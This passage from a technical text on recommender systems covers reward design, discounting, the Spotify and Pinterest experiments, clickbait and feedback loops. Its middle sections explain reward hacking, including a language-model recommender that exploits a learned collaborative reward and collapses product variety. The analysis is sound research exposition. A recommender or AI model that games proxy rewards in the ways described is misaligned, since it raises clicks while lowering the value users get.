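Clicks per user depends on who counts as a user. Suppose each group in the first example has ten readers. Before the second group leaves, the app gets 24 clicks from 20 readers, or 1.2 each. Afterwards, it gets 2 clicks per active reader but only 1 per registered reader. *Ratio metrics* (2014), a blog post about experiments at Spotify, warns that a bad feature can raise clicks per user by driving out people with little interest in the service. The post recommends using totals, or dividing by all the users registered in each test group, since that number doesn't change when people stop coming. The equivalent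 in an MDP is to add up each reader's rewards over a fixed period, counting zeros after the reader leaves.

The reward can also measure how regularly people listen instead of how much. In the podcast system of Maystre and colleagues, a show earns a reward of 1 for each day on which the listener plays it, however long they listen. Playing a show ten times in one day therefore earns it 1, while playing it once a day for ten days earns it 10.

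### How the discount factor changes the best choice

A small MDP with two items shows how much the choice of γ matters. Readers click on item A with probability 0.30, however often they have seen it. They click on item B with probability 0.20 the first time, and each showing of B raises this by 0.10, up to 0.60. The state is the number of times the reader has seen B, and the recommender shows one item at each step.

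| Showing | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click on A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a click on B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Over 30 recommendations, always showing A brings 30 × 0.30 = 9.0 expected clicks. Always showing B brings 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 1.4 expected clicks from the first four showings and 26 × 0.60 = 15.6 from the rest, for a total of 17.0. B catches up with A after three showings, at 0.9 expected clicks each, and is ahead from the fourth.

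A myopic recommender given these probabilities shows A, because 0.30 is greater than 0.20. Showing A leaves the state unchanged, so the recommender shows A again at every later visit.

To find how large γ must be for B to win, suppose that the interaction never ends. An item with a constant click probability p has the return

p + γp + γ²p + … = p / (1 − γ)

Always showing A therefore has a return of 0.30 / (1 − γ). For B, it helps to separate the starting probability from the four increases. The starting probability of 0.20 applies at every step and contributes 0.20 / (1 − γ). The first increase adds 0.10 at every step from the second onward. This is the same endless series delayed by one step, so it contributes 0.10γ / (1 − γ). The second increase starts one step later and contributes 0.10γ² / (1 − γ), and so on up to the fourth. Together:

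return of always B = [0.20 + 0.10(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)] / (1 − γ)

B is better when this exceeds 0.30 / (1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ, subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.10 gives

γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ > 1

The left side is 0.94 at γ = 0.50 and 1.004 at γ = 0.52, so B wins once γ is above about 0.52.

No mixture of the two items does better. Once B has been shown once, it is as likely as A to get a click and also improves the chances of later clicks, so there is no reason to switch back to A, and the only decision is whether to show B the first time.

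| γ | Return of always A | Return of always B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.44 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 2.18 | B |
| 0.9 | 3.00 | 5.10 | B |

Deployed and experimental systems have used values of γ on both sides of the threshold. Maystre and colleagues note that the news recommender DRN used 0.4 and that a product recommender used 0.9. With these click probabilities, DRN would show A and the product recommender would show B. Xu and colleagues used about 0.8.

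These values are not directly comparable, because a step may be one recommendation or one day. At Meta a step is a day, and the system discounts by the number of days between a user's interactions. If γ is 0.8 per day and readers see one recommendation per visit, then γ per recommendation is 0.8 for someone who visits every day, and the system would show them B, the item that grows on them. For someone who visits once a week, it is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, and the system would show them A.

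A designer who interprets γ as the chance that the user stays also assumes that recommendations don't affect that chance. To keep their theory simple, Maystre and colleagues assume that users leave with a fixed probability each day, whatever the service recommends. A recommendation in their model therefore can't gain or lose value by affecting whether someone leaves. The absorbing state in the e-commerce session model does allow for such effects.

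A recommender can also end up showing B without looking ahead. If a bandit algorithm happens to show B twice while trying out items, the reader's chance of clicking on it rises to 0.40, and from then on B is the better choice even if only the next click counts. A low γ removes the incentive to raise that chance, but doesn't prevent it from rising by accident.

### Spotify's podcast experiment

The best case for looking ahead comes from live tests, since the gain in the two-item example follows from invented numbers. Maystre and colleagues tested their system on a banner on Spotify's home screen that recommends one podcast. The old system picked the show the user was most likely to try. The new one gave each show a score:

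chance that the user tries it × (1 + expected number of later days on which they listen)

Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on one later day. The same listener has a 6% chance of trying a history series and would return to it on five later days. The old system recommends the interview show. The new one scores the interview show at 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and the history series at 0.06 × 6 = 0.36, so it recommends the history series.

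In each of the test's twelve national markets, editors picked between 3 and 74 shows exclusive to Spotify. During one week, each user got a single recommendation of a show they had never played, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. They randomly assigned users to four groups, one with the old system and one with the new. The third group's system used each show's average number of later listening days instead of a personal estimate, and the fourth's used the square root of that average to reduce its influence.

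For 37% of users, all four methods picked the same show, partly because some markets had few to choose from. The new system's 81% gain over the old one in minutes spent on the recommended show was measured among the other 63%. The new system also increased the number of days on which they played the show by 32%. Fewer people tried the show, so a team that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the new system despite these gains.

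The median listening time also rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans did not account for the gain. Most listeners would not have found the shows on their own. When Spotify chose a show for people but did not display the recommendation, they were about ten times less likely to discover it.

The test also supports an assumption that the Mitos bookshop model made without evidence: that a recommended item affects later behaviour the same way as one the person found alone. Maystre and colleagues trained their forecasts on people who discovered shows anywhere in the app, including through search, and the forecasts closely matched the later listening of people who found a show through the banner.

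The 81% figure refers to one show per person, so it is weak evidence of the effect on Spotify as a whole. A second test, on a row of podcast recommendations, ran for nine weeks and drew on tens of thousands of shows. In the eighth week, people with the new system spent 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. The number who had made a lasting discovery, a show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total, rose by 5.4%. The effect took many weeks to build up, so an early measurement would have underestimated it.

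These results strongly suggest that short-term predictions miss good matches between people and podcasts. Returning to a show for weeks is better evidence of enjoyment than trying it once, though both tests measured listening, not whether people were glad they had listened.

### Pinterest's downstream rewards

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a service for finding and saving pictures, adds what happens later in a session to the reward for a recommendation. The ranking model learns to predict these "downstream rewards" along with immediate responses, so Pinterest doesn't need a full reinforcement learning system.

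The researchers first looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting return. They took people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and checked who then used it on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% did. Days on which a person clicked more than usual tended to come before such a return. But when the researchers divided clicks by impressions, people with a higher rate than usual were less likely to become regular users. Saving more pictures than usual was linked to a return, whether measured as a count or per impression.

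Wang and colleagues at Pinterest interpret the reversal as a sign of broad but shallow browsing. Because the data are correlations and the model that used them predicted returns only moderately well, the team used the findings to choose rewards for live tests.

The first reward counts valuable actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, from the recommendation until the end of the session, and discounts later ones. The second penalises pictures that people enlarge and abandon within about a second without doing anything valuable afterward. The third favours pictures that the person responds to and that differ from all their established interests.

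Tests on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic and ran for about a month. Pinterest counts a session as successful if it includes at least one meaningful action, such as saving something, searching or enlarging a picture.

| Downstream reward | Change in successful sessions | Change in total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the session | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned pictures (second version) | +0.16% | +0.35% |
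| Responses to new interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

A separate test that rewarded later saves raised successful sessions by 0.16%. Pinterest also tried rewards for later actions elsewhere on the service. They raised successful sessions by 0.15% when used to rank related pictures and by 0.14% when used for notifications, and they raised the share of searches that led to a meaningful action by 0.25%. These effects are small, but each comes from changing one part of a large service that engineers have tuned for years.

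The first version of the penalty applied to everyone who left an enlarged picture within one second. Average results on the home feed improved, but this hid harm to less active users, whose continued use was least certain. A longer measurement showed that they were becoming less engaged and coming back less. The feed was also drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. Less active users typically decide faster, so a quick exit is weaker evidence that they disliked a picture. The second version lowered their threshold to half a second, after which the numbers of daily and weekly users moved upward among both less active and more active users.

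### Good matches and profitable changes

Xu and colleagues write that a policy succeeds in the long run by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". They cautiously limited the long-term estimate to less than 8% of an item's total score, and still got the 4–10% increase in conversions over six weeks, with 40 million users in each group.

That description fits a podcast that becomes part of someone's week, but it also fits changes the person would not welcome. Item B could be a science column that gets more interesting as the reader learns the basics, or a series of frightening crime stories that makes the reader anxious and keeps them checking for more. If the click probabilities are the same, any recommender with a γ above 0.52 will show B in both cases.

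A lower γ favors fast changes over slow ones, whether they are good or bad. Suppose one crime story were enough to raise the chance of a click on later ones from 0.20 to 0.60. The app would lose 0.10 of a click at the first showing and gain 0.30 at every later one, so it would choose crime stories whenever 0.30γ / (1 − γ) exceeds 0.10, which means any γ above 0.25. With a γ of 0.4, the app would still show the crime stories but reject the science column, which needs several showings to produce a net gain in clicks.

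## Reward hacking: when more clicks mean worse recommendations

The click reward for item B is the same whether B is a science column or a series of frightening crime stories. To call one of these outcomes worse, a designer needs a second reward function, the true reward, which measures what clicks are a proxy for. Here, the true reward is the value readers would put on a story after thinking it over. Suppose a click on A is worth 1 to the reader and a click on B only 0.2.

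| Policy over 30 recommendations | Expected clicks | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 9.0 | 9.0 × 1 = 9.0 |
| Always show B | 17.0 | 17.0 × 0.2 = 3.4 |

Switching from A to B nearly doubles the clicks and removes more than 60% of the value.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability by reversals of this kind. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

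J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected return. If π always shows A and π′ always shows B, both conditions hold, since 9.0 < 17.0 and 9.0 > 3.4. If no two available policies meet both conditions, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

The click reward can be hackable even when γ is low. With γ = 0.4, always showing A brings more clicks than always showing B. But suppose two policies both show B four times, after which one continues with B and the other switches to A. From then on, B brings more clicks per showing (0.60 against 0.30) but less value (0.12 against 0.30). Under the definition, the existence of such policies is enough to make the reward hackable, even if a learning algorithm would never find them.

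Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a recommender may use any policy that depends on the current state, including randomized ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if either the proxy or the true reward is trivial, meaning that every policy earns the same return. A trivial proxy is useless for training, so a useful one has to rank all policies as the true reward does.

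A small example shows why this is so demanding. Suppose an app shows one of three stories at every visit.

| Story | Clicks per 100 impressions | Value per 100 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 10 | 10 |
| Interview | 6 | 5 |
| Press release | 0 | 0 |

The stories rank in the same order by clicks as by value. If the app always shows the same story, switching to one with more clicks therefore never lowers value. But it can if the app is allowed to choose at random. A policy that shows the investigation 55% of the time and the press release otherwise gets 5.5 clicks and 5.5 units of value. Always showing the interview instead raises clicks to 6 and lowers value to 5.

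A policy that chooses randomly between fixed policies has an average return between theirs, so if clicks and value disagree about the relative sizes of the gaps between fixed policies, they will also rank some policies differently. In this app, clicks would be safe only if value were a fixed positive multiple of clicks, plus or minus a constant. The argument extends to larger MDPs because a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state.

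Skalse and colleagues also show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does help to consider only a finite list of policies. If the policies on the list don't all behave alike, at least one useful proxy is unhackable without ranking them exactly as the true reward does. But that proxy need not be clicks. The A and B policies are deterministic, and they are enough to make clicks hackable.

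Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning the omitted kitchen can at most make up for leaving one of the other rooms dirty. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A click reward omits whether the story was worth opening, which matters more than the click for most readers.

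### A less strict definition

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead define hacking relative to a base policy, such as the one a service already uses. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the states and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

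Suppose the news app's editors show item A half the time and item C the other half. Nobody clicks on C, and it has no value. Clicks therefore correlate perfectly with value in the editors' records and look like an excellent proxy for it. Over 30 recommendations, the editors' policy produces 4.5 units of value. A recommender that can also choose B will maximise clicks by always showing B, which produces only 3.4 units, so this is reward hacking under the new definition too.

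If the editors had shown A only 30% of the time, their policy would have produced 2.7 units, and the switch to B would count as an improvement, even though always showing A would produce 9.0. Whether the switch counts as an improvement therefore depends on how good the old system was. But the definition does capture how designers come to trust clicks. They look at data from a system that was not yet optimizing hard for clicks, where clicks and value are correlated.

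Laidlaw and colleagues derive a remedy from their definition. The recommender maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy, and the penalty can be smaller if the proxy and the true reward correlate more strongly. They prove a lower bound on how much this improves the true reward. The penalty they recommend compares the states that the new and base policies reach as well as the actions they take, which would matter for a recommender that gradually moves readers into unfamiliar states. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models, but not on recommendation. The method also needs a base policy under which clicks correlate with the true reward.

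### Clickbait

Clickbait gets more clicks from the first showing, whereas item B had to appear several times before it overtook A. In the earlier example of two headlines, even a recommender with γ = 0 chooses the teasing one, which gets 12 clicks per 100 readers against 8 for the honest one. If the true reward is the number of stories that people read to the end, this choice lowers it from 0.06 to 0.02 per impression.

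This can happen even when readers' interests stay the same and the recommender has no model of the future. A plain predictor that estimates both click probabilities perfectly makes the same choice, and better predictions only make that choice more consistent.

Readers click on a headline and picture before they see the story, so a click measures what they expected from it. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a study of recommendations on a news service, treats a click as a sign of interest and not of quality, and warns that clickbait will often raise CTR too. In its experiment, personalised recommendations raised CTR, mainly because impressions per user fell by 11.7% while clicks per user rose slightly. Readers in both groups read almost the same share of each article they opened; the share was 0.2% higher, in relative terms, in the group without personalisation.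 Readers apparently found something to click on with less scrolling, but there was no clear sign that they found better articles.

Producers make the problem worse when they learn what the recommender rewards. *After One-Click Video* (2026) models a platform that shows each new video to a few trial viewers and promotes the videos that do well. Some producers put their effort into the cover and the first three seconds, the parts a trial can measure. As more producers do this, a good trial result becomes weaker evidence that the rest of the video is good. In the model, if the amount of new content triples and all the added videos are mass-produced to just pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top group. This is a toy model, not a measurement, but it shows how a metric can become less reliable while the recommender stays the same.

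### Impulse and considered preference

People also click on things they would rather not spend time on, even when they know what they will get. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

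Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and the considered self thinks ahead and decides whether a visit is worth the time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the user's actual ones. The user goes through a stream of items, and four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as it wants more.
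- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item sets off an impulse to continue, whatever the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness".

On average, the user first consumes 1/(1 − q) items that the considered self wants. Then come p/(1 − p) further items that only the impulsive self wants, and each of these costs the user W. This gives

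session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the considered self does not open the app and both quantities are zero. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
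| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, sessions double in length while the user gets less out of them, until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the longest sessions always leave the user with zero utility. In a news app where every item takes a click to open, session length is the number of clicks, so under the same condition, maximizing clicks also leaves the user with zero utility.

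Better content can produce the same session length. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 because the content stays interesting for longer, the session again lasts 10 items on average, but the utility is 10. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish this improvement from the case in the fourth row of the table.

Moreishness is not always bad, because a gripping item may also be a good one. If raising p also raises v, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, utility peaks at 6 when p is 0.5 and sessions last 6 items. The longest sessions, of about 13.6 items, occur when p is about 0.90, and their utility is zero. In this example, a platform that raises p to increase engagement helps its users until p reaches 0.5, after which further increases harm them.

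The platform in this model tries to maximise its users' utility but goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. The conclusion depends on putting the considered self's preferences first, which is a judgement about whose preferences count. It also assumes that users can foresee how much a visit is worth to them. A user who underestimates how tempting the next item will be would keep coming back even though the visits left them worse off.

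### Watch time, comments and surveys

Companies recognised the weakness of clicks early and tried a series of replacements. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* reports that in early 2011, YouTube's recommendation team prioritised video views above everything else and set its algorithm to maximise clicks. Views soared, but users often moved quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones, partly because the recommendations were a poor fit.

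YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (March 2012) compared recommending videos by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped past it. The company moved its recommendations towards what people actually watched. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* described the result as "less clicking, more watching" and reported an immediate rise in the time people spent on videos across the site. Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views* reported that YouTube later changed its search ranking in the same way.

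Watch time fixed the simplest kind of clickbait, since a viewer who leaves after five seconds adds almost nothing to it. But it also rewarded length. Suppose ten people click on a three-minute video about fixing a tap and watch all of it, for a total of 30 minutes. Ten others click on a twenty-minute video with the same instructions and give up after eight minutes, for a total of 80. The second video scores higher if the reward is minutes watched. Rewarding the share of the video watched would favor the first, but it also gives producers a reason to cut videos short. YouTube noted that some had already done so to improve their retention rates, and warned that such tactics could backfire.

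Watch time also fails to separate the two selves in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, because unwanted minutes count the same as wanted ones. In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for a related gap between engagement and content. They used a language model to rate the depth of about 150,000 short videos from 0 (mainly amuses or stirs emotions) to 6 (builds a general principle the viewer can apply elsewhere). All 13 recommenders they tested predicted engagement reasonably well, but the videos they recommended were barely deeper than a random selection.

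Deng and colleagues conclude that such systems favour shallow videos, but their result supports a weaker claim, that optimising for engagement does almost nothing to select for depth. If the recommenders had favoured shallow videos, they should have scored below the random selection. Depth is also different from value, since someone may want a good joke at the end of the day.

To reduce clickbait, Facebook began considering in 2014 how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link, since a quick return suggested disappointment. In 2016 it added a system to detect headlines that exaggerated or withheld essential information. Both measures targeted mismatches between headlines and articles, so a misleading article could still do well if it had a plainly worded headline and held people's attention.

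In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that start conversations. The change gave comments and reshares more weight. It addressed a different complaint, that people were scrolling passively through videos and news. But arguments also produce comments. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a comment for 10. A post about a new baby scores 30 points with 20 likes and 1 comment, while a post that starts an argument scores 85 with 5 likes and 8 comments. Producers who notice this have a reason to provoke people.

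Surveys better capture people's considered preferences, because they ask people what they thought of something afterwards. YouTube has asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted time spent on videos rated four or five as valuable. These ratings can identify videos that people watched to the end but regretted. Most viewers never receive or answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings. When a recommender relies on those predictions, it can earn reward by recommending videos that the model overrates, as well as videos that people like.

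### Rewarding what happens after the click

Current systems usually combine many signals, but clickbait still appears when a system is trained only on clicks. *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the push notifications of the short-video company Kuaishou. As with a headline, the user has to decide whether to open a notification before seeing the video. Liang and colleagues found that training only on clicks led to clickbait recommendations, because clicks did not capture the quality of the content or the user's satisfaction.

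Their remedy looks at everything the user watches in the session after opening a notification. Each video starts with a score of 0 and gains or loses points for what the user does:

| What the user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Watches for long enough to count as a valid play, visits the author's profile or stays in the comments | +2 |
| Likes, follows, shares or comments | +1 |
| Leaves quickly | −2 |
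| Marks the video as disliked | −5 |
| Reports the video | −10 |

The training then compares videos within the session:

advantage = (video's score − session average) / session standard deviation

It raises the probability of videos with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Ordinary training on clicks continues at the same time, which keeps the model stable.

Liang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, giving more weight to clicks that led to longer viewing, but the share of test cases in which the right video was among the model's top 100 candidates fell from 39.6% to 33.9%. With the point system, it was 39.4%. In a live test, users completed 0.9% more of the videos they played and forwarded videos 7.6% more often with the point system than with training on clicks alone. Adding the point system also slightly raised the number of daily users without lowering CTR.

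This is good evidence that the new reward reduced the damage caused by clicks, but every entry in the table is still something a user does. A user who watches a video and posts an angry comment gives it 3 points, while one who watches quietly and learns something gives it 2. The penalties depend on users choosing to complain.

Comparing videos within a session also means that, after a session full of bad videos, the training promotes the least bad one as strongly as it would promote a good one. Suppose a user quickly leaves two videos, which score −2 each, and gives no signal about a third, which scores 0. The third video's advantage is 1.41, the same as if the first two had scored 0 and the user had properly watched the third, for a score of 2.

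### Rewards that another model supplies

A designer can award points for observed behaviour only on videos that someone has watched. To train on other recommendations, the designer can use a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a recommendation would be.

Such a model inherits the goal of whoever provides its training data. Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *PrefRec*, train one on what they call human preferences. A labeller, who may be a person or a program, looks at two histories of user behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model assigns a reward r to each step, and training adjusts these rewards to match the labels under the assumption that

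P(labeller prefers history 1) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₀) + exp(Σr₁))

where Σr₁ and Σr₀ are the total rewards of the two histories. The method spares the designer from having to say how much each recommendation contributed to the outcome. But Xue and colleagues illustrate the labeller's task with one user who becomes more active and another who becomes less so, and the labeller is meant to prefer the first. They read rising activity as a sign of satisfaction. The model therefore learns a preference for engagement, and nobody asks the users what they prefer.

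A learned reward can also have unintended faults. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) investigate one such case in detail in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*. Their recommender is a small language model that generates the next product to recommend from a shopper's history. After ordinary training on past histories, it learns from a collaborative reward, which is the score a second model gives each recommendation. The second model stays fixed during this stage, having already learned from many shoppers' histories which products tend to follow which.

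On a dataset of Amazon beauty products, with 15,750 test users and 7,819 products, the recommender initially ranked 1,317 different products first for at least one user. After training on the collaborative reward, this number fell to 837. Accuracy, measured by the share of users whose actual next product was among the ten recommended (the hit rate), fell only from 8.51% to 8.43%. This difference was not statistically significant, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the drop in variety.

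Li and colleagues call a fall of at least 30% in this number exposure collapse. When the second model ranked the whole catalogue by itself, it put 3,407 different products first, so the fall was not simply due to the model favouring a few products. Training on random rewards left the number at 1,313, so further training alone did not cause the fall either.

To find the cause, they split each score into two parts:

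score for user u and item i = average score of item i over all users + deviation for user u

The item mean contains no information about the individual shopper. Suppose a popular shampoo averages 8 and an unusual beard oil averages 4. For a shopper with a beard, the shampoo scores 7.5 and the oil 7, so the shampoo ranks higher by 0.5 on the full score. But the shampoo suits this shopper slightly less than it suits most people (a deviation of −0.5), while the oil suits them much more (a deviation of +3).

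Training on the item mean alone gave very different results from training on the deviation alone. The remedy, per-item centering, subtracts the item mean from the score, leaving only the deviation.

| Reward on the beauty data | Products ranked first for someone | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training stage) | 1,317 | 8.51% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.43% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% |
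| Full score minus half the item mean | 1,349 | 8.50% |
| Full score minus the item mean (centering) | 1,830 | 8.13% |

The item mean clearly contributes to the collapse, although the experiment doesn't measure how much. The mean plausibly does this because it is the same for every shopper, so updates from different shoppers all push towards the same products, while the deviations push in different directions and partly cancel out.

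On this dataset, centering lowered the hit rate by 0.3 percentage points relative to the full score, a small but statistically significant loss. The effect varied with the popularity of the product a shopper chose next. Among shoppers whose next product was of middling popularity, the full score had lowered the hit rate from 3.46% to 3.15%, and centering raised it to 3.92%. Centering did worse for shoppers who went on to choose a very popular product, which makes sense, because a product's general popularity helps predict what they will choose. Subtracting only half of the item mean restored the original variety with almost no loss of accuracy.

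This trade-off doesn't occur on every dataset. On a second dataset of sports products, the full score did more damage, cutting the number of first-ranked products from 840 to 169 and the hit rate from 4.73% to 4.18%. Centering raised these to 699 products and 4.33%. A variant that also puts the deviations of different products on a common scale reached 1,652 products and 4.64%.

Whether the collapse on the beauty data counts as reward hacking depends on the true reward. If the designer cares only about the average hit rate, almost nothing went wrong, but if they also want to serve people with less common tastes, the recommender scored higher by serving those people less well. The sports result is more clearly reward hacking because accuracy fell too. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier project, ReRe, in which collaborative rewards rose while accuracy fell. All these tests use recorded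 histories, so they cannot show how shoppers would have responded to the more varied recommendations.

### Does direct feedback prevent hacking?

If a reward model has exploitable errors, one option is to do without it. Kuaishou's OneRec team did this for the company's main video feed. The first version of OneRec, a model that generates recommendations directly, learned from a reward model that combined several goals. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the team warns that a recommender can exploit the reward model's biases without really improving, and suggests that rewards defined by user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking".

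The new reward adjusts playing time for video length, which addresses the main fault of plain watch time. It compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos of similar length. If a user watches 45 seconds of a one-minute video, and that is at least as long as 8 of their last 10 viewings in that group, the video scores 0.8. Videos scoring in the top quarter of a training batch get a reward of +1, videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and all others get 0.

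In live tests, the team compared this direct feedback with a reward model and with a mixture of the two. These are the changes relative to the first version of OneRec in the main Kuaishou app:

| Measure | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

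Direct feedback did slightly better on time in the app, and the reward model did much better on likes, comments and forwards. The team attributes this to what each reward measured. Direct feedback came mainly from playing time, while the reward model combined many goals.

The trade-off was sharper in an earlier test, where the direct-feedback version learned only from videos that the older recommendation system had chosen. Watch time rose by 1.1%, but comments fell by 5.0% and forwards by 2.2%. Once the training data included the new model's own recommendations, these losses turned into gains. This suggests that the source of the data mattered as well as the reward.

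Direct user feedback closes the gap between what the reward model predicts and what users do, because the system observes real behaviour. It does not narrow the gap between what users do and what they value, so the suggestion that user feedback avoids hacking is too strong. In the A and B example, the clicks came from real readers, with no reward model involved, and the recommender still lost more than 60% of the value. YouTube's hopping viewers in 2011 also gave genuine feedback. Elsewhere in the report, the OneRec team says more cautiously that user feedback mitigates the risk.

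None of these tests measured how much people valued what they watched, so they cannot show that the new reward was hacked. Fewer comments might even be an improvement. But one result is concerning by the team's own standards. When the complete new system handled all requests in a test group, likes, comments and forwards rose by about 10% or more compared with the first version, and time in the app also rose, but views of newly uploaded videos with little viewing history fell by 44.7% in the main app and by 36.7% in its Lite version. The test changed both the model's architecture and its reward, so we cannot tell which caused the fall. However, nothing in the reward discouraged it, since the reward scores each viewing separately and has no term for whether new videos get a chance to find an audience.

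## Feedback loops: when the recommender changes its own data

A recommender learns from clicks, but its recommendations also affect who comes back and what they want to read. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. A program that learned to predict car crashes from summer data will receive different data in winter, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the program didn't cause the change in weather. A collision alarm that makes drivers brake does change its own data, in a way its designers want.

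The shift can take two forms. If x stands for the type of user and y for what that user clicks on, they are:

- Covariate shift, a change in P(x), or who uses the service. A news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones.
- Concept shift, a change in P(y | x), or what a given user clicks on. People who have seen a false story once tend to find it more believable the next time, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and they may then click on more stories like it.

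Covariate shift and concept shift can each raise CTR without any improvement in the recommendations. The news app's CTR rose through a covariate shift when the less interested group of readers left. The growing appeal of item B was a concept shift.

### Drift without a reward for it

A system can cause both kinds of shift even if nothing in its reward favours them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. At each step, a user in the first group has a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and a user in the second has a 50% chance. Users who get none leave. A new user replaces each of them, and the chance that the newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. On average, the first group shrinks to 470 after one step and to about 263 after ten. Real users are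 more patient, but the example shows how a small difference in service can build up into a large difference in who remains.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study the other form, changes in one user's interests. They give the user an interest μ in each item, which can be any positive or negative number, and a click probability of 1 / (1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and a showing without a click lowers it by δ. If the click probability is p, the expected change per showing is therefore

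δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by 0.46δ on average. At μ = −1 the user clicks 27% of the time, and interest falls by the same amount on average. Mild interest therefore tends to grow into strong interest, and mild dislike into strong dislike. Jiang and colleagues call the process degenerate if the user's interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that this is certain to happen with an item that keeps being recommended if two conditions hold. First, each step is limited in size. Second, strong interests keep growing, and strong dislikes keep deepening, at more than some minimum average rate. A user who tires of a topic after seeing a lot of it would not meet the second condition.

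They then simulated five recommenders, each showing 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. The value of δ varied by item and was negative for about half of them, so clicking those items lowered interest.

| Recommender | Which items it shows | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those with the highest δ | Fastest by far |
| Oracle | Those that interest the user most now | Second |
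| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest random draws from its estimates of appeal | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty | Fourth |
| Random | Any five | Slowest |

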